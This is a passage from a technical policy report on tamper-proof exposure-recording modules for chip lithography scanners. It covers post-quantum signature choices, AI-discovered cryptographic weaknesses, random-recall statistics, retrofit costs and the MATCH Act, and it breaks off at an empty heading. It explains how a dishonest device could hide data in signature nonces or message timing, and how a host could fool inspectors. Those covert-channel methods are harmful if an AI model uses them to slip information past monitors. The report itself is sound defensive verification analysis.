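On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming would not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms in the statement. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

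Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive government systems to hurry the same change. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that elliptic-curve schemes with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems includes such curves but not RSA. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits.

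That objection doesn't explain why the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems but makes no such exception for P-256, the most common of the smaller curves. The earlier guidance left out both. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys in the certificates used to verify other certificates, but will still trust 2,048-bit RSA keys there. Valsorda's reading seems more likely, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

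A module designed today should therefore not depend on P-256, which is difficult because so many security chips use it. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. A scanner could use RSA as a stopgap. RSA signatures are slower, but that hardly matters for a module with 12 seconds for each wafer.

Garrett suggests that a weak key inside a TPM may still be worth having if breaking the algorithm costs more than extracting the key. He guesses that extraction would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. This is less reassuring for a scanner, because a good HSM should be much harder to open than a TPM, so the algorithm would become the cheaper target sooner. Attacking the algorithm also carries no risk of setting off an alarm.

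Older records can still be useful after the announcement. If the inspector already has a copy of last year's signed records, the host can't change that copy by calculating the key now. But records the inspector hasn't yet collected from the factory are at risk.

### Choosing a signature for thirty years

Several post-quantum schemes could sign firmware. The sizes below are for common settings, with P-256 for comparison.

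| Scheme | What its security rests on | Signature size | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | No practical limit |
| LMS | Hash functions | 1,140 bytes | About a million |
| XMSS | Hash functions | 2,500 bytes | 1,024 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices, a kind of regular grid in many dimensions | 4,627 bytes | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | No practical limit |

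LMS and XMSS suit a boot ROM because checking their signatures takes little more than the hashing that the ROM already does. The signatures are also only a kilobyte or two, which is tiny next to the firmware. However, an LMS or XMSS key is a large set of one-time keys, and if the signer uses one of these twice, for example after restoring a backup, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. A firmware maker signs rarely enough to keep careful track of which one-time keys it has used. A module that signed 2.4 million wafer summaries a year, as in the earlier example, would use up a million-signature LMS key in about five months, so ML-DSA is more practical for exposure records.

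Newer schemes can have shorter signatures, but putting a recent design into permanent memory is risky. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack on HAWK, then a candidate in NIST's search for more post-quantum signatures. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier attacks had not used. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000.

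For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to find the private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to regain their intended strength.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not work on ML-DSA, so the attack gives no direct reason to avoid the finished standards. But HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. If a designer had put it in a boot ROM, every chip with that ROM would have had a weakened start-up check for the rest of its life.

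Anthropic's later work was more relevant to ML-DSA. In November it gave outside cryptographers a quantum algorithm for certain problems on the kind of lattices that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of those cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far less computation and are still far from feasible. The algorithm matters to theory because it shows that security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the lattices in a certain way.

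In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) also finds that the standards are unbroken, but wants cryptographers to reassess their strength. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace.

For a scanner, this suggests using hash-based signatures in the boot ROM and ML-DSA-87 for the exposure records, where an update could replace the algorithm. Waiting for more certainty would be a mistake. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells US agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030, when a scanner delivered in 2027 would be only three years old.

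The sensors need similar care, because a small sensor might use a cipher designed for low-power devices, and these ciphers have often had less scrutiny. Anthropic reports a practical attack on a 13-round version of one such cipher, LEA, that takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full 24-round version remains secure. Anthropic's best new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, also works only on a shortened version and is completely impractical, so AES looks like the safer choice where the sensor can run it.

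### Old firmware and new AI models

Sound mathematics doesn't help if the program that implements it has a bug. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers tried it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. AI now finds so many bugs that the people who check and fix them struggle to keep up.

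This is a problem for a module whose firmware rarely changes. Each year the host could search the same code with a better model, and it would have no reason to report what it found. Suppose the inspector updates the firmware once a year, the host finds a usable flaw at a random time, and the next update happens to fix it. The host could then use the flaw for six months on average, long enough for one scanner to print about 1.2 million large AI chips at the earlier rate of 300 an hour. With monthly updates, the host could use it for about two weeks on average, long enough to print about 100,000 chips.

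The defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and they can start before anyone installs the module. Its program should be small enough to search thoroughly, unlike a scanner's main control software. The defenders could search again whenever a stronger model appeared and send out corrections, provided that both sides accepted whoever signed them. These corrections wouldn't fix flaws that only an attacker had found.

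Updates can also go wrong, and factory operators will resist them if one failure can stop a scanner. NXP lists support for an alternate firmware image among the T4240's features, which gives a board a second copy to start from if the main one fails its check. The second copy must not be an old version with known flaws, or a host could deliberately cause a failure to make the board load it.

### Limiting the damage from a break

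Since no module or algorithm is certain to last thirty years, the treaty also needs ways to limit what a successful attack is worth.

| Measure | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A different key in every module | Using one stolen key to sign for other scanners | Repeating the attack on each module, or breaking the algorithm |
| Scheduled replacement | Using a stolen key for decades | Breaking the new module as well |
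| Surprise recall for examination | Physical tampering with the module | Attacks that leave no marks |
| Two modules of different design | Attacks that work on only one design | False data sent to both |
| Seals checked on visits | Opening cabinets unnoticed | Copied seals, and tampering that nobody sees until the next visit |
| Keys that evolve | Forging earlier records | Forging later ones |

Replacement is the easiest of these options to justify on cost. If inspectors changed the module in each of the 314 EUV scanners every five years, they would need about 63 new modules a year. At an assumed $20,000 each, those would cost $1.3 million a year, less than 1 percent of the price of one EUV scanner. Each new module would have a fresh battery and could use a newer algorithm. The host could still steal a key, but a key stolen at a random time would stop working after two and a half years on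 average.

The boards with their own keys would be harder to manage. ASML reuses about 90 percent of the parts that come back from the field and its own factory, so a board could end up in another scanner. Each time that happened, the inspector would have to cancel the board's old registration and issue a new one.

Two modules could also protect against the failure of one algorithm if one module signed with ML-DSA and the other with SLH-DSA. The host would then have to break both schemes, one based on lattices and the other on hash functions, to forge a record by cryptanalysis alone. The two signatures would take up about 12.5 kilobytes per wafer, or 30 gigabytes a year for the fast scanner in the earlier example.

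Seals would slow physical attacks, since the host would have to open the cabinet, alter the module and restore both. The tachograph's seals did not reliably show tampering, so each scanner seal should have a random pattern that the inspector photographs at installation and checks against the photo at each visit.

### The arithmetic of random recall

In a surprise recall, inspectors would choose some modules at random, remove them the same day, and take them apart in a laboratory. Suppose they examine a fraction q of all modules each year, and an examination always reveals tampering. One altered module then escapes for n years with probability

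(1 − q)ⁿ

| Modules examined each year | Escapes for 1 year | Escapes for 5 years | Escapes for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Recall works much better against a host that has to alter many modules. With 10 percent examined each year, the chance that none of 20 altered modules is examined in the first year is 0.9²⁰, about 12 percent. Recall is weak against a host that needs only one scanner for a short time, because that scanner could print 10,000 large chips in 33 hours, probably long before anyone chose its module for examination.

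Laboratories also miss things. If an examination finds tampering with probability d, and a module that passes goes back into service, the chance of escape becomes

(1 − qd)ⁿ

With q at 20 percent and d at one half, an altered module has a 35 percent chance of escaping for ten years, instead of 11 percent. This assumes that each examination is a fresh chance to find the damage. If taking the module apart destroys it, or if the attack leaves marks that the laboratory can never see, there is in effect only one chance, and the formula is

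1 − d × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The chance of escaping detection for ten years is then about 55 percent, and it never falls below 50 percent however long the inspectors continue. If a side-channel attack leaves no marks, d is zero and recall achieves nothing. Better laboratory methods may help more than extra recalls.

At 20 percent a year, inspectors would examine about 63 of the 314 modules. If the laboratory wrongly reported tampering in 1 percent of untouched modules, it would accuse an innocent host about twice every three years, so a second laboratory should probably confirm each finding of tampering.

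Recall at this rate uses as many modules as replacing every module every five years, so one programme could do both. But purely random selection would leave about 3.5 percent of the modules, or 11 of the 314, still in place after 15 years, so the treaty should also set a maximum age.

The inspectors must also make sure they receive the right module, because the host could give them an untouched spare. Before removing the module, they should send it a random number to sign. A host that had extracted the key could copy it into the spare and pass this test, so the maker should also record a physical feature that is hard to reproduce, such as the random capacitances of a protective cover.

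### Keys that change every day

Evolving keys protect the past after a theft. In the simplest version, the module replaces its key each night by the rule

new key = H(old key)

and erases the old one. Someone who steals the key on day 900 can calculate the keys for day 901 onwards. They cannot calculate the key for day 899, because nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards. This version suits keys that two devices share, such as the module and a sensor. For signatures, the module would create a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. The inspector could follow the chain of signatures from the first key to the latest.

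If the module makes each new key pair from fresh random numbers, an inspector may also be able to detect a theft. The host can use the stolen key to sign its own successor, but the real module will sign a different one, and an inspector who receives both will know that somebody copied the key. To hide the theft, the host would have to keep the real module cut off from then on and answer every request itself. At the next recall, it would have to explain why the module could not sign with the latest key, or find a way to load that key into it.

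Evolving keys work only if the module actually erases the old ones, but a key that changes daily has little time to leave an imprint in memory. They also fail if the signature algorithm is broken, because the host could then calculate the old private keys from the old public ones.

A simpler protection is to send the inspector a hash of each day's records. The hash is only 32 bytes, and the host can't change those records later without causing a mismatch, whatever happens to the keys. Evolving keys are most useful where the factory allows no outside connection and the records have to stay in the scanner until the next visit.

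## Could scanners already installed be retrofitted?

A treaty that protected only new scanners would miss nearly every machine that prints chips today, and most of those machines will run for many more years. The EU has made international hauliers replace older tachographs, but a tachograph is a small dashboard device and probably easier to replace than a scanner is to retrofit. Nobody seems to have published a plan for retrofitting scanners, so the costs and times below are estimates.

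### How many scanners there are

ASML counts 314 working EUV scanners, which is the most reliable figure for any part of the world's scanner fleet. Most are in Taiwan and South Korea, with smaller numbers in the United States, Ireland and Japan.

Immersion scanners are harder to count. These DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines, and they are the ones that can make advanced chips without EUV light. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reports that ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024. If ASML shipped 60 to 100 a year over the 15 years before that, and nearly all of them still work, the world had roughly 1,000 to 1,600 ASML immersion scanners at the end of 2024.

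*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, puts the number of DUV machines in China at more than 300, presumably meaning immersion scanners. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous industry writer @lithos_graphein, mentions an estimate of 350 advanced machines.

Many of the Chinese machines are fairly new, which would make a retrofit easier because one design could fit a large share of them. AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 for $5–7 billion, or $56–78 million each, mostly from ASML's NXT:1980Fi series. According to IO+, they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At AEI's prices, $13 billion would buy about 170 to 230 immersion scanners, so perhaps half the Chinese fleet or more is less than three years old. Ages vary more in other countries. ASML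 has sold NXT immersion scanners since about 2009, and some of its older immersion models are probably still working.

ASML makes all the EUV scanners and ships about 90 percent of the immersion scanners. Nikon makes nearly all the other immersion scanners. That would be 110 to 180 machines if Nikon's share had always been about 10 percent, but it was probably higher in the past. Canon makes simpler DUV scanners but no immersion ones. Chinese companies' share is close to zero, although the chipmaker SMIC is testing an immersion scanner from the startup Yuliangsheng, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). A retrofit designed with ASML would therefore cover most of the machines that matter, but Nikon's would need their own designs.

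### Four kinds of retrofit

The table compares four options, from the least to the most invasive. Requalification means showing that the scanner still prints accurately after the change.

| Retrofit | What it would prove | Scanner idle for | Requalification | Models it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update that signs the logs | Nobody without the key changed the log after signing | 4–12 hours | A few test wafers | Models that still receive software updates |
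| External recorder on existing data ports | When the data arrived, and that nobody has changed them since | 0–24 hours | None for a network connection; timing tests if it taps internal wiring | Nearly all, from any maker |
| New boards in selected places | Which firmware ran on those boards, and what they reported | 2–7 days | Dose, focus and alignment tests, then trial product wafers | Models for which the maker can build a compatible board |
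| New control cabinet | Which firmware ran on nearly all the controllers | 3–10 weeks | Close to that of a newly installed scanner | Models that the maker still produces or refurbishes |

A software update is the quickest retrofit to install, but its value depends on where the scanner keeps the signing key. If the key is in an ordinary file, a host with administrator access can copy it and sign anything. A TPM, which some main computers may have, would prevent copying but would still sign a false log. Sending the inspector a daily hash of the log, as suggested earlier, would at least force the host to commit to a false log before knowing what the inspector would ask about.

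The external recorder would be a secure module in its own box beside the scanner. Factories already collect data from their machines over a network, and the recorder could receive the same data. It could also have its own electricity meter and, on some scanner models, a passive tap on the trigger signals. A host could still unplug the box or connect it to a simulator. But the key would be in secure hardware, and inspectors could install the box without ASML's source code and perhaps without ASML's engineers.

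Replacing boards brings the protection closer to the exposure. The obvious candidates are the dose control board, the master board that sends out the scan triggers, and the cards that supervise the stage controllers. Each new board would have secure boot and its own key. Factories would worry about the effect on accuracy, particularly in China, where they rely on multiple exposures for the finest layers. AEI writes that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. A small alignment error after the retrofit could ruin those layers, and the factory might not know for certain until it had tested finished chips weeks or months later.

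Replacing the control cabinet would give the inspector the most evidence, but it would mean rebuilding a large part of the machine. The best time to do it would be when the scanner is already out of service, for example when ASML refurbishes it or a factory moves it to another site.

### What a retrofit might cost

Lost production is likely to cost more than the hardware. If the factory has spare capacity, an idle hour costs roughly the scanner's depreciation, which is about $2,000 for a $70 million scanner written off over five years at 8,000 hours a year. If the scanner is the bottleneck, the factory loses five finished wafers an hour, based on the earlier round figures of 100 wafers an hour and 20 passes per wafer. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that is $50,000 an hour.

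| Retrofit | Hardware, labour and development | Lost production | Total per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | $50,000–150,000 | $8,000–600,000 | $60,000–750,000 |
| External recorder | $50,000–200,000 | $0–1.2 million | $50,000–1.4 million |
| New boards | $0.3–1 million | $0.1–8.4 million | $0.4–9.4 million |
| New control cabinet | $2–7 million | $1–84 million | $3–91 million |

The second column spreads development over 300 scanners:

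- The software update takes 50 to 150 engineer-years at $300,000 each.
- The recorder is a $20,000 HSM plus interfaces, testing and fitting.
- The new boards cost $60–150 million to develop, and each scanner needs three to ten of them at $30,000–50,000 apiece.
- The cabinet accounts for 10 to 30 percent of the control system, which Zhang and Huang value at almost a third of the whole machine.

The ranges are wide because the cost depends heavily on whether the factory can spare the scanner. At the top of the range, a new cabinet costs more than a new scanner, so no factory would agree to it at that price. The cheaper options could fit into planned maintenance, which AEI says immersion scanners need about every six months. That would avoid most of the lost production. For 300 scanners, external recorders would cost between $15 million and $420 million, and new boards between $120 million and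 $2.8 billion. By comparison, the Chinese factories spent over $13 billion on the machines in little more than two years.

Skilled labour may limit a retrofit more than money does. Ten crews that spent five days on each scanner could fit new boards to 300 machines in 150 days. Fitting a new cabinet might take seven weeks per scanner, in which case the same crews would need about four years. AEI reports that Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies (the processor parts of its AI chips) in 2026. If production continued at that rate and the crews worked through the fleet steadily, scanners not yet retrofitted would print about 3.2 million dies during those four years. It would therefore make sense to put an external recorder on every scanner first and replace boards later.

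### What older machines lack

Some older scanners have processors without secure boot, and a software update can't add it because the host could rewrite the update too. If ASML left secure boot off in its P4080 motion controllers, a technician could in principle enable it by burning fuses during the retrofit. The host could already have burned in its own key, but the technician would probably notice because ASML's firmware would fail the start-up check.

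Old operating systems cause a different problem, because once the supplier stops issuing security patches, a host can exploit any flaw published afterward. Moving the control software to a newer system would mean retesting tens of millions of lines of code. It would probably be better to leave the old main computer alone, treat everything it reports as a claim by the host, and connect the module to newer boards underneath it.

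Those boards would still receive data from older ones. Nothing published suggests that the boards in today's scanners check where a message came from, so a new dose board could sign its readings without verifying that its inputs were genuine. The maker would have to replace every board on the path from the sensor to the module, or add a small device at each end of the cable to authenticate the data. The second option is cheaper, but it adds a delay and would not suit the fastest links.

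Spare boards may also be hard to find. Chips go out of production long before scanners do, and the maker then has to redesign the board around a new chip. This is expensive, but the replacement would probably come with secure boot.

Retrofitting 300 scanners would leave 300 sets of working boards with none of the new protections, and a host could put a set back in to run a scanner without leaving a record. Inspectors should take the old boards away or watch someone destroy them. That would not remove every copy, since a host might buy boards from unauthorised suppliers of machine parts. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes such suppliers as rampant in the chip industry.

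### Scanners altered before the module arrives

A retrofit adds the module to a scanner that the host has had sole access to for years. If the host has already tampered with a sensor or a cable, the module will sign false data from the start, and its attestations will still be valid.

Chinese companies have reasons to open these machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats a story from unnamed sources that a Chinese team damaged an ASML scanner while taking it apart and had to ask ASML to repair it. If true, the story suggests that the team's skills were limited. Others seem more capable. Former ASML engineers at a Chinese laboratory reportedly helped build a prototype EUV machine by studying parts of older ones, according to War on the Rocks, an American security publication.

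Most alterations would have nothing to do with falsifying records. AEI describes Chinese factories upgrading older immersion scanners to make better chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* notes that an ordinary replacement part is hard to tell from an upgrade, especially when a third party does the work. Inspectors might find unfamiliar parts in half the scanners they opened and could not treat each one as evidence of cheating, so a part that falsified data would be easier to hide.

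An inspection at installation could still establish a good deal:

- Inspectors could compare serial numbers, boards and cables with the maker's records of how it built and serviced the machine. This would reveal crude additions, but not a copied board with a genuine-looking label.
- They could read the firmware directly from the memory chips with their own equipment, rather than rely on the hashes that the boards report.
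- They could put their own light meter on the wafer stage and compare it with the scanner's dose readings.
- They could choose the number of fields and the dose at random, watch the scanner expose test wafers, count the printed fields under a microscope, and check the result against the record.

Running test wafers is the most direct check, because it compares the scanner's record with actual wafers. Suppose an altered scanner omits wafers from its record at random, one in 200 on average. A test with 50 wafers would have a 22 percent chance of including an omitted wafer, and a test with 600 would have a 95 percent chance. At 36 seconds per wafer, the larger test would take six hours.

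However, the host could keep accurate records until an engineer used a particular recipe to make it falsify them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that worked similarly, recognising emissions tests and running the engine cleanly only during them. Test wafers show that the sensors and the record can agree, which is useful for calibration, but they can't rule out a hidden trigger.

Installing new parts would do more than testing the old ones. If inspectors bring the dose board, its detector and the cable between them, earlier tampering with the old parts no longer matters. This is a strong reason to replace boards rather than add a recorder outside the machine. The light source, mask reader and main computer would still be the host's, so inspectors would concentrate on those. They should also photograph the inside of each cabinet and seal it, which would make later changes easier to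 spot even if inspectors can't be sure the machine hadn't already been altered.

### Who would do the work?

ASML's engineers are the natural choice to fit the modules because they know the machines, have the test software, and already work full time on site in many factories. In China, however, ASML hires most of its engineers locally, and specialists come from the Netherlands only for certain jobs. Toolmakers also often use subcontractors, according to ChinaTalk. Most of the people fitting the modules would therefore live under the laws of the state that the modules are meant to check. That state also owns many of the factories. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that most of the large toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. Foreign inspectors would at least have to be present when the modules are fitted.

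In 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill that could keep ASML out of many of these Chinese factories altogether. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, even machines they could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese factories. Washington was already pressing the Dutch to stop this servicing in April 2024 (Fortune, *U.S. widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024).

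The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied countries 150 days to adopt American restrictions, which could be extended once by 90 days. If they did not, the US would claim authority over their machines because the machines contain American technology. The restrictions would cover all immersion scanners going to China and all facilities of five Chinese chipmakers. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) lists the five as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

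The bill's definition of servicing would cover every kind of retrofit described here. It includes installation, calibration, testing, customisation and updates to software or firmware, whether in person or remote. Governments would require a licence for this work and would normally refuse to grant one. Sending the module itself could also be illegal, because the restrictions on the five companies' facilities extend to foreign products with any American content, including a Dutch module with one American chip. The text introduced in April has no exception for arms-control work, although Congress could add one in a sentence.

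Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt from the countrywide rules. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have such factories, so a retrofit could be tested at one of them even if the bill passed.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved its version. By July, the Senate version was due to go into the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). ChinaTalk considers the two versions the same in substance, but @lithos_graphein, writing later in the year, attributes the servicing ban specifically to the Senate version.

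Opposition grew as the vote approached. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) does not say whether the MATCH Act was one of them.

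On 8 December the bill's fate was still undecided. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and says it might not be included in the defence package. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against the bill. If it became law at the end of December in its April form, the deadline for allies would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension. ASML's performance-tracing tool took about six years, so no retrofit could be ready by then.

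### Would Chinese factories manage alone?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to cripple the Chinese fleet. CNAS argues that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance that only ASML can provide, and that without it the fleet would degrade significantly within a year. With maintenance, the machines might last 30 years. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says the ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If they are right, a ban would achieve much of what a treaty would, because scanners that can't print don't need to be fitted with a module.

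ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. At an event in November, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), he said that makers know what condition their machines are in by servicing them. If ASML left, he said, others would immediately take over the work under another name, and ASML would lose control of the machines. He added that this had already happened to some competitors' equipment, and that the factories using it were still running normally. ASML's finance chief has also warned that the bill would speed up China's development of its own scanners, according to a Reuters report relayed by the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

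ASML has a financial interest in this argument, since IO+ puts its service revenue in China at $1–1.5 billion and the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But the evidence for a rapid collapse is also thin. CNAS attributes the six-month maintenance interval to a single unnamed expert. The engineers who do most of the maintenance already live in China, and ChinaTalk expects them to continue it for other employers at higher pay.

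Parts would be harder to replace than people. ChinaTalk gives the example of the laser, which wears out and usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute. Lenses and precision stages would presumably be harder to replace. The most likely result seems to be a slow decline, in which factories shut down some scanners and use their parts to keep the others running.

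That could be worse for a retrofit than either a working fleet or one that had stopped working. Boards would move between machines without anyone telling ASML, and Chinese firms would write their own software patches. After a few years, ASML's records would no longer match what was in the cabinets, and its firmware hashes would match fewer scanners. An inspector would then have little to check a machine against when the module was installed. The host's own engineers might be the only people able to fit one.

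Supporters of a ban reasonably reply that no treaty exists and that China has not offered to let anyone put modules in its scanners. Maintaining the fleet for a hypothetical inspection would help Huawei make AI chips in the meantime. They would therefore prefer that China have fewer scanners, rather than more that somebody might be able to monitor one day.

As a compromise, ASML could continue servicing only the scanners that carry a recorder. The factories would get parts and updates in return for accepting inspection, and ASML's engineers could check the seals on their regular visits. This would work only if the factories need ASML, as supporters of a ban believe they do. The bill would have to change, and Beijing would probably have to consent, because decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

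## How could the factory and the inspectors both trust the same module?

Factories might resist a retrofit even if ASML's engineers were free to carry it out. Inspectors worry that the host will forge the exposure records. The factory worries that a sealed foreign box will leak its process secrets, stop its production, or sign false evidence against it. Either side could ease its own fears by building the module alone, but that would worsen the other side's.

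The Cold War powers had a similar disagreement. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States saw promises to disarm as empty without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union saw attempts to verify military activities before disarmament as a form of spying.

### The reported shut-off in Taiwan

In 2024 the Taipei Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The sources said ASML could shut the machines off remotely and had reassured Dutch officials about this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024), a technology news site, adds, based on the same anonymous sources, that the shut-off could work through the software updates ASML supplies during maintenance.

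The companies have said much less on the record. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in September 2023 that an invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable", but did not explain how. ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data. EUV machines need constant servicing, so ASML could probably stop them eventually by withholding parts, even if no remote switch exists. The reports cover only EUV machines, so they aren't evidence that China's DUV scanners have a switch.

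If the reports are right, TSMC already accepts that its supplier ASML can stop its most important machines. But ASML would lose its biggest EUV customer if it misused that power, whereas an inspector from a rival state might benefit from misusing it.

### A seismometer on the other side's territory

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s. To check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests, each side wanted seismometers on the other's territory. The inspector needed data that the host couldn't forge. The host wanted to read everything the seismometers sent, in case they were also transmitting military secrets, so they could not encrypt their data.

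Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls the solution authentication without secrecy. *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, describes the equipment. In outline, the scheme works like this:

1. Both sides seal the instruments in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers themselves would detect anyone digging.
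2. The sealed package generates its own private key, which neither side ever sees, and gives out the public key.
3. The package signs its readings and sends them in a form that anyone with the public key can read.
4. The host checks that each message contains only the expected data, then passes it on.
5. The inspector checks the signature, which the host cannot forge.

If an official held the private key instead, a government could disown embarrassing data by claiming that the official had defected and forged them.

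Early hardware from Sandia National Laboratories used secret keys that the inspector also needed. In Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a seismic station authenticates its data in one-second blocks, changes keys automatically, and destroys them if someone tries to raise the package. But Simmons points out that a host that gets such a key in advance can forge messages, so it has to wait until after each message to check its contents. The inspector can forge messages too, which makes the data weak evidence to anyone else. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), also from Sandia, recommends public keys for treaties with many members.

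Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) goes further by chaining several authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A scanner could have one signing unit from the inspectors and another from the host. Every record would need both signatures, so neither side could forge one alone. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on old records, the inspectors' signatures would still authenticate them.

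Simmons regarded this as a complete technical solution, but only for tampering with data after the sensors had produced them. The assumption that the data are genuine to begin with is more reasonable for a seismometer set in concrete than for a sensor inside a scanner, where the host can interfere with the light or the cables.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found that such a device could secretly leak information about its host. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a plan in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a one-bit message indicating whether a missile was present. Simmons realised that the signature could also carry the ten bits needed to identify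 the silo.

ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader who doubts that Simmons remembered the missile plan correctly. The cryptographic problem doesn't depend on that history, though. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains it using DSA, a US signature standard. The signer picks a new random number k for each signature, and one part of the signature is

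r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q

where g, p and q are public numbers. Each k gives a different signature, and all of them are valid. A dishonest device can try one k after another until ten chosen bits of r spell out its secret message. This takes about 1,024 tries on average. The host finds nothing wrong with the signature, and only an accomplice knows which bits to read.

A scanner module that makes 200 signatures a second would need about five seconds for this search, and it would have 12 seconds per wafer even on the fast scanner in the earlier example. Over 2.4 million wafer summaries a year, the module could secretly send out 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. That could include many of the dose and focus settings that a factory most wants to hide.

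*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA in its simplest form, where each message has only one valid signature. But RSA isn't safe against quantum computers. ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant scheme that otherwise suits exposure records, allows many valid signatures for the same message. It has a mode without fresh random numbers, but the factory can't tell from outside whether the module is using it.

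To avoid this, the factory could keep the signatures on site. Each day it would send out only a hash of the signed records, which it can calculate itself, so the module cannot hide data in it. Inspectors would check the signatures on their next visit, using a computer that never leaves the site. The host could send a false hash in the meantime, but it would then have no signed records to match it. However, inspectors might not discover a forgery for weeks.

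A module can also leak information through the timing of its messages. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites a maximum of about 82,000 hidden bits per second on an ordinary one-gigabit link. Holding messages briefly and sending them on a fixed schedule prevents most of this leakage. For a scanner, one message of fixed length at the same time every day would be enough.

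### What nuclear inspectors use now

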